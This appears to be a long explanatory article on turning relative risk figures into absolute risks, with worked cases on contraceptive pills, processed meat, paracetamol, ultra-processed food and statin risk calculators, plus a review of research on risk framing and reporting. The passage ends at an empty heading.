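Williams (2013), in *Absolute versus relative risk*, a post for the charity Cancer Research UK, examines two headlines. One warned that childhood CT scans could triple the chance of brain cancer, and the other that one alcoholic drink a day raises the risk of breast cancer by 5%. The CT study also found a tripling for leukaemia. Among children under 10, the baseline is 0.4 in 10,000 for brain tumours and 0.6 in 10,000 for leukaemia, so tripling both adds about one case of each per 10,000 children scanned. The 5% increase adds 60 breast cancers per 10,000 women. Williams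 does not give the baseline for breast cancer, but it must be about 1,200 in 10,000, because 60 is 5% of 1,200. The 5% increase therefore adds about 30 times as many cases per 10,000 people as the two triplings combined, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the breast cancer risk is over a lifetime and the children's risks cover only childhood.

### The procedure

1. Name the outcome, the group and the period.
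2. Identify what the percentage is relative to.
3. Find a baseline for that group over that period, without the exposure or treatment.
4. Multiply the baseline by the relative risk.
5. Write both risks as cases per 1,000 or per 10,000 people.
6. Repeat with a low and a high baseline.

Step 1 is easy to skip. Williams cites newspaper reports of a "70% increase" in cancer among women after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The figure came from a World Health Organization estimate of a rise in lifetime thyroid cancer risk, from 0.77% to 1.29%, among girls exposed as infants in the most contaminated area. A woman in Tokyo who applied the 70% to her own risk of any cancer would be using the wrong outcome, the wrong group and a baseline dozens of times too high.

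Step 6 matters because readers rarely know their baseline precisely. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10*, a guide for officials, gives an example in which halving the risk prevents 50 events per 1,000 people in a high-risk group and 5 per 1,000 in a low-risk one. An official who did the calculation only once, with an average baseline, would miss this difference.

None of these steps tests whether the exposure causes the outcome. If it doesn't, the two absolute risks may still accurately describe two groups of people, but giving up the exposure would not lower anyone's risk. The cases below differ a good deal on that question.

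### The 1995 contraceptive-pill warning

On 19 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried twice the risk of venous thromboembolism (a blood clot in a vein) as older pills. This was the risk of having a clot during a year of use. Only 1% or 2% of these clots are fatal.

The Independent's *Health* gives the absolute risks as 15 in 100,000 for the older pills and 25 in 100,000 for the newer ones. The relative risk is therefore 1.67, rounded up to a doubling in the warning. If 100,000 women switched from the newer pills to the older ones, about 10 fewer would have a clot each year. Ann Furedi, director of the Birth Control Trust, told the newspaper that the government could have announced the research as good news, because it showed that even the newer pills were safer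 than doctors had thought.

Many women stopped taking the pill instead of switching. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, estimated the consequences by comparing conceptions just before and just after the announcement. Women on either side of that date should differ only in whether they had heard the warning, so the warning probably caused any sudden jump. Over the next five months conceptions rose by more than 7%, abortions by more than 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Most of the increase was among women under 25 and women of lower social class.

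The Independent reported that the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996, an increase of 1.5 per 1,000, or 150 per 100,000. That is 15 times the number of clots that switching from the newer pills would have prevented among 100,000 users. The scare may not have caused the whole increase, and only some women of that age were taking the newer pills. An often-quoted estimate for England and Wales is 13,000 extra abortions in the year after the warning.

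Pregnancy also causes clots, at a rate of about 60 per 100,000 women, compared with about 5 per 100,000 for women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill. A woman who stopped taking a newer pill and became pregnant raised her risk of a clot from about 25 to about 60 per 100,000. Across a group, stopping still reduced the number of clots unless more than about a third of the women conceived. If 36% conceived, with a risk of 60, and the other 64% had a risk of 5, the average would be about 25, the same as on the newer pill. Switching to an older pill lowered the risk from 25 to 15 without any extra pregnancies.

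Researchers argued for years over whether the newer pills caused the extra clots. Del Bono and colleagues write that new evidence later disproved the original studies, citing a study from 2000. Most later research supports the original studies. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, reports that epidemiological studies since 1995 have shown a higher risk with the newer pills. *A Tale as Old as Time*, a review of concerns about contraception, reports that by the end of 1998, three major studies without funding from the pills' manufacturers had found the higher risk, while three with such funding had not.

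The estimate of the baseline risk turned out to be less reliable than the relative risk. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency put the yearly risk of blood clots at 5 to 7 per 10,000 women for older pills and 9 to 12 per 10,000 for pills with gestodene or desogestrel.

| | Older pills, per 100,000 a year | Newer pills, per 100,000 a year | Relative risk | Extra clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures quoted after the 1995 warning | 15 | 25 | 1.7 | 10 |
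| European Medicines Agency, 2013 | 50 to 70 | 90 to 120 | about 1.7 | about 40 to 50 |

The relative risk is almost the same in both rows, but the number of extra clots is four or five times as high in the second, probably in part because doctors had become better at detecting clots. A woman who correctly calculated the absolute risk in 1996 from the best figures available would have got an answer several times too low. The newer pills' added risk was still small, at roughly 1 woman in 2,000 or 2,500 a year. A warning that gave a range of baselines would have covered both possibilities.

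### Processed meat and bowel cancer

In October 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, announced that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, roughly one hot dog, raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. The increase is relative to people who eat 50 grams less a day, and it applies to people who keep up the habit for years.

According to Cancer Research UK's figures at the time, about 61 in every 1,000 people in Britain get bowel cancer at some point in their lives. The baseline, the rate among those who eat the least processed meat, is about 56. Multiplying 56 by 1.18 gives 66, so eating 50 grams a day adds about 10 cases per 1,000 people over a lifetime. Multiplying the national figure of 61 instead would give 72, which is too high because that figure already includes people who eat more processed meat.

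| Lifetime baseline, per 1,000 | With 50 g a day, per 1,000 | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a country where bowel cancer is uncommon) | 24 | 4 |
| 56 (Britons who eat little processed meat) | 66 | 10 |
| 112 (twice the British baseline) | 132 | 20 |

The last row is a rough guide for someone whose parent or sibling had bowel cancer, which about doubles the risk. The estimate assumes that processed meat multiplies this person's risk by the same 1.18, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the average effect.

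The absolute risk depends on the period as well as the group. If 8 in 1,000 people in their fifties get bowel cancer within ten years, an 18% increase adds 1.4 cases per 1,000 over that decade. This ten-year figure is the right one for comparing the sandwich with another ten-year risk, but a person deciding what to eat for the rest of their life needs the lifetime figure.

IARC put processed meat in its top category, "carcinogenic to humans", which also contains tobacco. The category records how sure IARC's experts are that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. The odds ratio for smoking and lung cancer in Doll and Hill's interviews was 14, compared with 1.18 for processed meat. The evidence on meat comes mostly from observational studies, though it has held up fairly well. According to Live Well News' *Ultra-processed food showed no link to colorectal cancer* (2026), researchers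 at the US National Cancer Institute followed 461,682 older Americans for a median of 18.8 years and again found more bowel cancer among people who ate more processed meat, but no link with ultra-processed food as a whole.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

In September 2025 the US government advised pregnant women to limit their use of paracetamol (Tylenol), citing studies that linked it to autism. In one of these studies, Alemany and colleagues (2021) pooled data on more than 70,000 European children and reported that those exposed before birth were 19% more likely to have autism symptoms in the borderline or clinical range. That figure is an odds ratio, and symptoms on a questionnaire are a different outcome from a diagnosis, so readers should not multiply it by the rate of diagnosed autism.

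Ahlqvist and colleagues avoided both problems in a 2024 study of 2.48 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. They published the absolute risks of an autism diagnosis by age 10, which were 1.33% for children not exposed to paracetamol in the womb and 1.53% for exposed children. Women who take paracetamol in pregnancy differ from women who don't, for example in how often they have infections or migraines, so the researchers then adjusted for recorded differences. They also compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, because siblings share their parents, much of their genetic inheritance and usually their home.

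| Comparison | Ratio | Extra autism diagnoses by age 10, per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed and unexposed children, no adjustment | 1.15 | 2 |
| After adjusting for recorded differences | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| Between siblings | 0.98 | about zero |

(The last two ratios are hazard ratios, which compare how fast diagnoses accumulate in the two groups. For an outcome this rare they are almost the same as relative risks.)

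Here the causal question matters more than the baseline. The percentage shrinks from 15% to 5% and then disappears as the comparison improves, which suggests that something other than the drug explains the original difference. Only 7.5% of mothers in the Swedish records are recorded as taking paracetamol, compared with about half in many other studies. Some users must have been counted as unexposed, which would make a real effect harder to detect. But it is hard to see how that could have made the link weaken at each stage in the table.

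A worried parent can still put a limit on the harm by assuming that the adjusted 5% is entirely causal, which leaves only the baseline uncertain. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 32 in 1,000 American eight-year-olds had autism in 2022, ranging from about 10 per 1,000 at a site in Texas to 53 per 1,000 at one in California. A 5% increase would add 0.5 cases per 1,000 at the Texas site, 1.6 nationally and 2.7 at the California site. The sites probably differ so much because doctors and schools in some places look harder for autism, so the baseline depends on them as well as on the children.

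### Ultra-processed food in September 2026

*Researchers pooled 51 studies of 8.8 million people* (Ellery, 2026) lists increases in risk for adults who ate the most ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and ready meals. The increases were 31% for digestive diseases, 27% for depression and anxiety, 24% for cardiovascular events, 18% for death from any cause and 12% for cancer. The pooled analysis also found a 14% increase in the risk of cardiovascular events for each extra 100 grams eaten a day. The 24% and the 14% are based on different comparisons, so a reader has to choose one before looking for a baseline rate.

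Ahmed (2026), in *Higher UPF intake linked to heightened risk of multiple chronic health issues*, announced the results for the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. The headline and summary mention a "heightened risk" of disease and death but give no baseline. SciTechDaily's *The More Ultra-Processed Food People Ate, the Higher Their Risk of Disease* (2026), a version credited to BMJ Group, explains that 24% does not mean that 24% of these people had a cardiovascular event, but it leaves out how many did. ABC News' *Eating more ultra-processed foods linked to worse health, study finds* (2026) gives the percentages and the number of Americans living with obesity, but not the rate of illness or death among people who eat less of these foods.

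Individual cohort studies report baseline rates. *Associations of ultra-processed food consumption with cardiovascular disease and all-cause mortality* followed 60,298 people aged 40 or older in UK Biobank, a British health study. Over a median of 10.9 years, 10.0% had a cardiovascular event and 4.3% died. Kityo and Lee (2023), in *The intake of ultra-processed foods, all-cause, cancer and cardiovascular mortality*, recorded 3,456 deaths among 113,576 Korean adults over a similar period, or 3.0%. These rates cover everyone in each cohort, so the table estimates the risk for lighter eaters by dividing the overall rate by 1 plus half of the relative increase. This assumes that half of each cohort were heavy eaters.

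| Outcome over about 11 years | Overall, per 1,000 | Lighter eaters | Heavy eaters | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular event, UK (24%) | 100 | 90 | 111 | 21 |
| Death, UK (18%) | 43 | 39 | 46 | 7 |
| Death, Korea (18%) | 30 | 28 | 33 | 5 |

The pooled 24% increase may not apply to Britain. The UK Biobank researchers found a 17% increase in their own data, and the same method then gives 16 extra cardiovascular events per 1,000 people instead of 21.

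Baselines can also change the order of the list, so the percentages alone cannot show which link harms the most people. Ellery's headline that heart disease and cancer "weren't the strongest links" is true of the percentages. But a 31% increase in digestive diseases means more extra cases than a 24% increase in cardiovascular events only if digestive diseases are more than about 77% as common to begin with (0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77).

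It is much less certain that these foods cause the harm than that processed meat does. According to Live Well News' *Ultra-processed food linked to higher rates of seven chronic conditions* (2026), every study was observational, participants reported their own diets, and the researchers rated most of the results as low certainty. People who eat a lot of these foods may also smoke more, exercise less or have less money. ABC News nevertheless wrote that cardiovascular risk "was found to increase by 24% after consuming higher amounts", which wrongly suggests that the studies were experiments. The 21 extra events per 1,000 are a difference between two groups with different diets. Changing diet might prevent fewer events than that, perhaps far fewer.

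### Simvastatin in the Heart Protection Study

The same steps work for a benefit, with a multiplier below 1. In the Heart Protection Study, simvastatin cut deaths from coronary disease by 18%. Over five years, 6.9% of the placebo group died of coronary disease, compared with 5.7% of the simvastatin group. That is 69 deaths per 1,000 people without the drug and 57 with it, a fall of 1.2 percentage points, so 83 people had to take it for five years to prevent one coronary death.

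The researchers assigned the drug at random, so there is little doubt that it caused the difference. The choice of outcome still matters. Deaths from all causes fell by only 12% in relative terms, but by 1.8 percentage points in absolute terms. A leaflet that quoted the 18% would therefore sound more impressive than one that quoted the 12%, even though the 18% represents fewer lives saved.

Most people considering a statin have a five-year risk of coronary death above or below 6.9%. If the 18% relative reduction also applies to a healthier person with a 1% risk, the drug prevents 1.8 deaths per 1,000 people, so about 560 people have to take it for five years to prevent one death (the number needed to treat). If it applies to a sicker patient with a 15% risk, the drug prevents 27 deaths per 1,000, and the number needed to treat is 37.

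### How a new risk calculator changed who should take a statin

Before prescribing a statin, doctors usually find a patient's baseline risk by entering age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into a calculator, which estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. American doctors long used the Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013. In 2023 the American Heart Association released a replacement called PREVENT.

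| | Pooled Cohort Equations (2013) | PREVENT (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 25,000 people, in studies that mostly began decades earlier | 6.6 million people, 1992 to 2017 |
| Ages covered | 40 to 79 | 30 to 79 |
| Race | Separate equations for Black and white people | Not used |
| Kidney function | Not used | Used |
| Outcomes | Heart attack, stroke and coronary death | The same, and separately heart failure |
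| Average ten-year risk for US adults aged 40 to 75 | 8.0% | 4.3% |

Anderson and colleagues calculated the averages in the last row in 2024 by applying both sets of equations to the same national sample of Americans. Deaths from heart disease fell steeply between the older studies and the newer records, so the older equations reflect the higher risk people faced at the time of those studies.

Suppose a statin cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter, which is close to what large trials have found. Here is one patient with the average risk on each calculator.

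| Calculator | Ten-year risk without a statin | With a statin | Events prevented per 1,000 | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.0% | 6.0% | 20 | 50 |
| PREVENT | 4.3% | 3.2% | 11 | 93 |

The patient and the drug are the same in both rows. The 2018 US cholesterol guideline recommended a statin for most people whose ten-year risk was 7.5% or more, so this patient would get one with the first calculator but not with the second. Anderson and colleagues estimated that switching calculators and keeping the old threshold would cut the number of Americans eligible for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke from 45.4 million to 28.3 million, although no trial had found statins to be any less effective.

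The newest US guideline, issued in 2026 by the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, adopts PREVENT and lowers the thresholds. Doctors generally recommend a statin when the ten-year risk is intermediate, now 5% to 10%, and discuss one with the patient when it is borderline, now 3% to 5%. In 2018 the intermediate range began at 7.5% and the borderline range at 5%. The average patient in the table therefore moves from a statin recommendation to a discussion about one.

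Lowering the threshold makes sense if the old calculator overstated the risk. If it roughly doubled everyone's estimated risk, a 7.5% threshold meant treating people whose true risk was about 4%. Doctors who kept the 7.5% threshold with an accurate calculator would require almost twice the benefit they used to accept, though nobody had decided they should. The threshold is a judgement about how much benefit justifies daily tablets, and changing how baseline risk is estimated without checking the threshold changes how much benefit is required.

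PREVENT also gives a combined risk for heart attack, stroke and heart failure, which is higher than the risk for heart attack and stroke alone. The 2025 US blood-pressure guideline applies its 7.5% threshold to the combined risk. The cholesterol guideline's thresholds are for heart attack and stroke alone, so a patient who compared the combined risk with them would overestimate the case for a statin.

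### Where to find a baseline

Someone without a risk calculator for their condition can estimate their baseline risk from a trial's comparison group, a disease registry or a long-term population study, though each source tends to be inaccurate in a different way.

| Source | Advantage | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group of a trial | Same outcome and period as the relative risk | Participants may be much sicker or healthier than the reader |
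| Disease registry or death records | Covers a whole country or region | Includes exposed and treated people, and only the cases that doctors diagnosed |
| Long-term population study | Records exposures and outcomes in the same people | Volunteers tend to be healthier than average |
| Risk calculator | Uses the person's own details | Goes out of date, and may not suit people unlike those in its data |

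The comparison group's rate is the easiest baseline to find, but it is often the worst one for a particular reader. Combining it with the published ratio reproduces the trial's result, but the reader wants a prediction for someone outside the trial. In the lung-screening example, the trial volunteers died less than half as often as the people in the national survey, so using their baseline would have halved the estimated benefit.

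Registries, by contrast, include people who would never join a trial. Their rates need a correction for the exposed people they contain, as with the 61 and the 56 for bowel cancer, and a check for the effect of treatment. If many people in a country already take statins, its recorded heart attack rate is lower than it would be without them, and using that rate as the baseline would make the drugs look less useful than they are.

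Differences in diagnosis are harder to correct for. A registry includes only the clots or autism cases that doctors identify, so its rate can rise for years because doctors are identifying more cases, even if the condition is no more common. Two sources may also report different rates for the same country and period solely because of differences in diagnosis. It is usually best to calculate the absolute risk with both rates.

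### The reference-class problem

Even with a good source, the reader still has to choose which group to look up. One person may be a 55-year-old, a man, a non-smoker, a resident of Glasgow and the son of someone who had a heart attack, and each of those groups has its own rate of heart disease. Philosophers call this choice the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), noting that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

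For four 55-year-olds with identical readings (total cholesterol of 213, HDL or "good" cholesterol of 50, systolic blood pressure of 120, no diabetes and no smoking), the Pooled Cohort Equations give a ten-year risk of 2.1% for a white woman, 3.0% for a Black woman, 5.3% for a white man and 6.1% for a Black man. It isn't obvious which equation to use for somebody with one Black and one white parent, and doctors generally used the white equations for Asian and Hispanic patients. PREVENT gives the two men the same estimate because its developers left race out, regarding it as a social category and not a biological cause of heart disease. Doctors can add a measure of neighbourhood deprivation.

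An equation that leaves out race still depends on a choice of reference class. PREVENT estimates the patient's risk from people with the same readings, whatever their race, while the older equations used people with the same readings and the same race. Both rates can be accurate for their own groups. The choice between them depends partly on whether race still predicts risk once the readings are known, and partly on whether it is fair to base treatment on race.

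Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrowness and reliability conflict, because each added characteristic makes the group more like the patient but also smaller. If 3 out of 50 people in a narrow group have had the outcome, the observed risk is 6%, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 16%. A broader group of 50,000 might give a precise estimate of 4%, though for people who resemble the patient less.

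Sometimes there is no single narrowest class with a known risk. Suppose records show that 30 in 1,000 people with a patient's blood pressure have a heart attack within ten years, and 100 in 1,000 people with the patient's family history do, but nobody has counted people with both. To combine the two rates, a statistician has to assume how the characteristics interact, for example that each multiplies the risk by a fixed amount. That assumption has the same weaknesses as applying any other ratio to a new baseline.

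The reference class should match the person on everything that affects their risk except the exposure the percentage applies to. If someone looks up the rate of bowel cancer among people who eat a lot of processed meat and then adds 18% for the meat, they count the meat's effect twice.

The choice of class affects a decision only when the possible baselines fall on different sides of the break-even baseline. Suppose one of the two men would take a statin if at most 100 people had to take it for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke. If the drug cuts the risk by a quarter, his break-even baseline is 1 / (100 × 0.25), or 4%. Both estimates of his risk, 5.3% and 6.1%, are above 4%, so he should take the statin. If he would accept at most 70 people, the break-even baseline rises to 5.7%, and he should take it only if his risk is 6.1%.

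## How people judge percentage claims that omit the baseline

Looking up a baseline takes effort, and many people decide about a drug or food from the percentage alone. Medical researchers and psychologists have tested how people respond to such percentages and whether supplying the baseline changes their choices.

### A heart drug offered to 1,519 Danes

Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, tested whether people can tell a weak drug from a strong one by its relative risk reduction. Interviewers asked 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over to imagine that their doctor had found they had a slightly increased risk of a heart attack and offered them a daily tablet. The tablet had mild side effects, cost about £45 a year and cut the risk over three years by a percentage that a computer picked at random from 10% to 60%. The computer also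 picked about half of the people to hear a baseline, which was that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years.

| Relative reduction | Deaths prevented per 1,000 people | Would take the drug, baseline given | Would take the drug, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 2 | 56% | 65% |
| 30% | 3 | 54% | 62% |
| 40% | 4 | 58% | 57% |
| 50% | 5 | 60% | 60% |
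| 60% | 6 | 64% | 57% |

(The second column assumes that deaths fall by the same percentage as heart attacks.)

The strongest drug prevents six times as many deaths as the weakest. The tablets cost about £135,000 per death prevented with the weakest drug and £22,500 with the strongest. Yet the size of the reduction barely affected people's choices. In the two groups combined, 49% accepted the drug when it cut the risk by 10%, and between 58% and 60% accepted it at every larger reduction.

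The baseline made no clear difference either. Overall, 57% of people who heard the baseline accepted the drug, compared with 58% of those who did not. Among people who heard it, acceptance rose with the percentage, from 50% to 64%, but the trend was no longer statistically significant without the 10% group. Each figure in the table comes from only 106 to 152 people, so it could be about 9 points too high or too low.

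Sorensen and colleagues had expected the baseline to discourage people by showing how small the benefit was. They suggest that everyone may already have inferred a low baseline from the phrase "slightly increased risk", or that some people could not do the arithmetic. They tested only one baseline, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have reacted to a baseline of 10 in 100.

About three-quarters of the people said they had no difficulty understanding the size of the drug's effect, whether or not they had heard the baseline. Those who had not heard it could not have known how many deaths the drug would prevent, but few seem to have noticed that a number was missing. People did seem to have considered the drug's price, since those with higher incomes were more likely to accept it.

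### The baseline that people supply themselves

People who hear only a percentage may still have some baseline in mind. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) measured that baseline in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*. In March 2019 the BBC's news website carried two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chance of the condition by 50%. The other reported that 9 in 100 people who ate that much had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one portion. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who followed a link at the end of the story to a survey.

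Farmer and colleagues asked 189 readers of the 50% version to estimate the two absolute risks. The median estimates were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the true figures, but 97% of the readers got the risks wrong. The typical estimate of the higher risk was off by 11 in 100, more than half of the true value, while the typical reader who had seen the absolute figures recalled them exactly. The researchers attribute the accurate medians to a "wisdom of the crowd", in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but this does not help an individual reader whose guess is wrong. They also doubt that the medians would be as accurate for an obscure disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

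The readers had chosen to take part and were unusually well educated, with four in five holding a degree. The website showed the absolute version by default and could show the 50% version only in some browsers, so assignment to the two groups was not perfectly random. Readers found both versions equally interesting and equally easy to understand. But readers of the 50% version rated it as harder if they first had to estimate the absolute risks, probably because trying to do so made them realise how little they knew.

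When a claim omits the baseline, people's guesses about it can change their decisions. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports a 1997 telephone survey that asked 952 adults in Michigan about a friend at high risk of a crippling bone disease. Two-thirds would recommend a drug that greatly reduced her risk. Some of them then heard that the drug would "double her risk of breast cancer", and the share recommending it fell by more than two-thirds. Others heard that the risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the fall was smaller. The wording made no difference when people heard about a benefit, a lower risk of heart disease. The researchers think that the absolute figures for heart disease were close to what people already assumed, while those for breast cancer were far lower than they assumed.

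For every 10,000 women in the scenario, the drug added one case of breast cancer and prevented 30 cases of heart disease, whose rate fell from 1 in 200 (50 per 10,000) to 1 in 500 (20 per 10,000). When people heard about both effects, twice as many recommended the drug if both were in absolute terms as if both were in relative terms. Hembroff and colleagues conclude that relative figures led people to irrational choices, which is a little unfair to the people who were alarmed. The lifetime risk of breast cancer behind the Cancer Research UK example is about 1,200 in 10,000, and doubling that would be a disaster. The interviewers gave no period for any of the risks, so a listener who thought of a lifetime was reasoning well from a sensible baseline, though not the one in the scenario.

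News coverage can distort readers' guesses about a missing baseline. Farmer and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis of print media in which tobacco received 23% of the space that its share of deaths would justify, and illegal drugs received 1,740%. Readers who judge how common a danger is by how often it is in the news would guess a baseline far too low for tobacco and far too high for illegal drugs, so they would misjudge the absolute size of the same percentage change in each.

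### How persuasive a relative reduction is

*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an internet trial with 2,978 people, mostly from North America and Norway. The participants imagined having high cholesterol and a 6% risk of heart disease over ten years, which a statin costing $50 a month would cut by 30%, to 4.2%. Each participant saw this benefit in one of six formats: the relative reduction, the absolute reduction, the number needed to treat, the percentages with and without the drug, the number of tablets needed to prevent one case, or whole-number counts of people.

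Among those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose to take the statin, compared with 51% to 56% in the other five groups.

Before seeing the benefit, participants had rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay for the tablets and to take one every day. Carling and colleagues combined these ratings into a score, which was high for people who minded heart disease much more than the cost and bother of the tablets. They estimated how likely people with different scores were to take the statin.

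| Score | Saw the relative reduction | Saw an absolute format |
|---|---|---|
| Low (lower quartile) | 66% | 46% |
| Middle (median) | 76% | 55% |
| High (upper quartile) | 84% | 63% |

People's own values affected their choices in every group, as they should. But the relative format raised the share choosing the statin by about 20 percentage points at each level of concern about heart disease, so people who cared relatively little and saw the 30% figure were about as likely to take the statin as people who cared a lot and saw an absolute figure. The trial cannot show which group chose better.

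Other studies have found gaps at least as large. Perneger and Agoritsas asked every doctor in Geneva and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients whether a new drug was effective if it reduced deaths but had more side effects than existing drugs (I.M. Matters, *Risk framing alters perception of benefit*, 2011). Farmer and colleagues give the percentages. Hembroff and colleagues cite a study of family-practice patients who considered a cholesterol drug.

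| Who answered | Said yes to | Relative format | Absolute format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users (Carling and colleagues) | Taking a statin | 74% | 51% to 56% |
| Geneva doctors | Calling the drug effective | 94% | 68% |
| Geneva patients | Calling the drug effective | 90% | 67% |
| Family-practice patients | Taking a cholesterol drug | 88% | 42% |

Medical training did not protect the Geneva doctors, but an earlier survey found a much smaller gap between relative and absolute figures. In *Measured enthusiasm*, Naylor, Chen and Strauss asked 100 doctors in Toronto teaching hospitals in the early 1990s to rate results from a trial of a cholesterol drug on an 11-point scale from "harmful" to "very effective". Doctors who saw relative reductions gave ratings at most 0.6 points higher than those who saw absolute ones. The number needed to treat had a far larger effect. When doctors read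 that 77 people had to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack, their ratings were 1.8 points lower than for the same result given as an absolute reduction, and 2.3 points lower than for the relative reduction. Yet 1 in 77 is the same benefit as an absolute reduction of 1.3 percentage points.

### Looking larger, persuading more and confusing people

These experiments measure different effects of a percentage, which can make a benefit look larger, make people more willing to accept a treatment, or leave them with a worse understanding of it. Each effect can occur without the others. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* combined 35 studies and reported the three effects separately. The table gives the differences between formats in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. A positive number means the format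 named first scored higher, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Better understood | Benefit looks larger | More persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative over absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction over number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction over number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

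The evidence is strongest for persuasion. A standardized difference of 0.66 means that the average person who saw a relative reduction was more persuaded than about three-quarters of the people who saw an absolute one. The evidence that relative reductions look larger than absolute ones is weaker, because the interval almost reaches zero. The review found no difference in understanding between the two, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. People understood the number needed to treat least well.

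A reader can understand "50% lower" and still not know their own risk, so the result for understanding need not conflict with the large errors in the BBC experiment.

Supplying the baseline does not always help. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, gave 101 Brazilian dentists a scenario in which 4 in 100 patients with gum disease would lose several teeth if untreated. Treatment cut that risk by 25%, to 3 in 100, and treatment with antibiotics cut it by 50%, to 2 in 100. One group read the percentages along with the 4% baseline, and the other read the counts. The dentists then said how many patients in 100 would avoid this tooth loss because of each treatment. Only 25% of those who read percentages and 31% of those who read counts gave both correct answers, 1 and 2.

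The most common answers in the percentage group were 25 and 50, as if every patient would otherwise have lost teeth. Many dentists in the group given counts answered 97 and 98, which credited the treatment with saving the 96 patients who would not have lost teeth anyway. Overestimates of 20 patients or more were more common with percentages (69%) than with counts (45%). Yet the dentists who read counts rated the treatment as more effective, contrary to the Cochrane average, and the two groups were about equally willing to recommend antibiotics. The trial was small and its participants were young dentists on postgraduate courses, so it does little to overturn the pooled result on persuasion.

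All these people were answering questions about imaginary patients or drugs. None of the 35 studies in the Cochrane review measured what people actually did. The women who stopped taking the contraceptive pill in 1995 show that a relative risk can change behaviour. But no comparable group heard only the absolute figures, so nobody knows how many women would have stopped after hearing those instead.

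### What journals, advertisers and health websites publish

In *Ratio measures in leading medical journals*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues reviewed 222 papers published in 2003 and 2004 in six leading journals, including the *BMJ*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that 68% of the papers left the absolute risks out of the abstract. The abstract gave the absolute risks in 62% of the randomised trials and 21% of the cohort studies, which follow groups of people without assigning them to a treatment. Schwartz and colleagues regard these results as a best case, because less prestigious journals have fewer editors and statisticians to catch the omission.

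More recent figures are no better. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* covers 385,867 abstracts, of which 27,144 gave an effect estimate. Only 2.0% of those gave both a relative and an absolute estimate (2.7% for 2015 to 2021). These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is, since an abstract may give the risk in each group without subtracting one from the other. But full trial reports seldom give both measures either, according to the reviews cited by *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*.

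Press releases often omit the baseline, and advertisements include it even less often. Farmer and colleagues cite an analysis of press releases from medical journals in which only 55% of those that compared two groups gave the base rates. In one study covered by the review *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, 13 of 174 advertisements stated a relative risk reduction, none stated an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat, and only 2 gave data from which a doctor could work them out. Farmer and colleagues also mention a heart drug advertised as giving 42% fewer deaths from heart attacks, with the absolute risks, 8.5% and 5%, in the small print.

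Public health bodies also report reductions in risk in relative terms. Most British websites that estimated how much cervical screening reduces risk did so, against expert advice, according to *How is cervical cancer screening information communicated in UK websites?*. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, describe a worse habit, "mismatched reporting", in which an organisation gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. Their example is a US task force's advice on sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, which reported that screening cut the risk of death by 59% and that the instrument perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations.

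A reader cannot weigh 59% against 1 in 1,000 without the baseline rate. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* (Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of screening to teach the difference between relative and absolute figures. In its example, a relative reduction of 25% is an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so about 1 person in 1,000 benefits. That makes the benefit between one and ten times as common as a perforation. The benefit also matters much more if it is a life saved and the perforation can be repaired. Such lessons are rare. Zacher and colleagues cite a search that found 415 teaching materials on judging health claims but only nine articles on how relative effects can mislead.

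### Reporting rules

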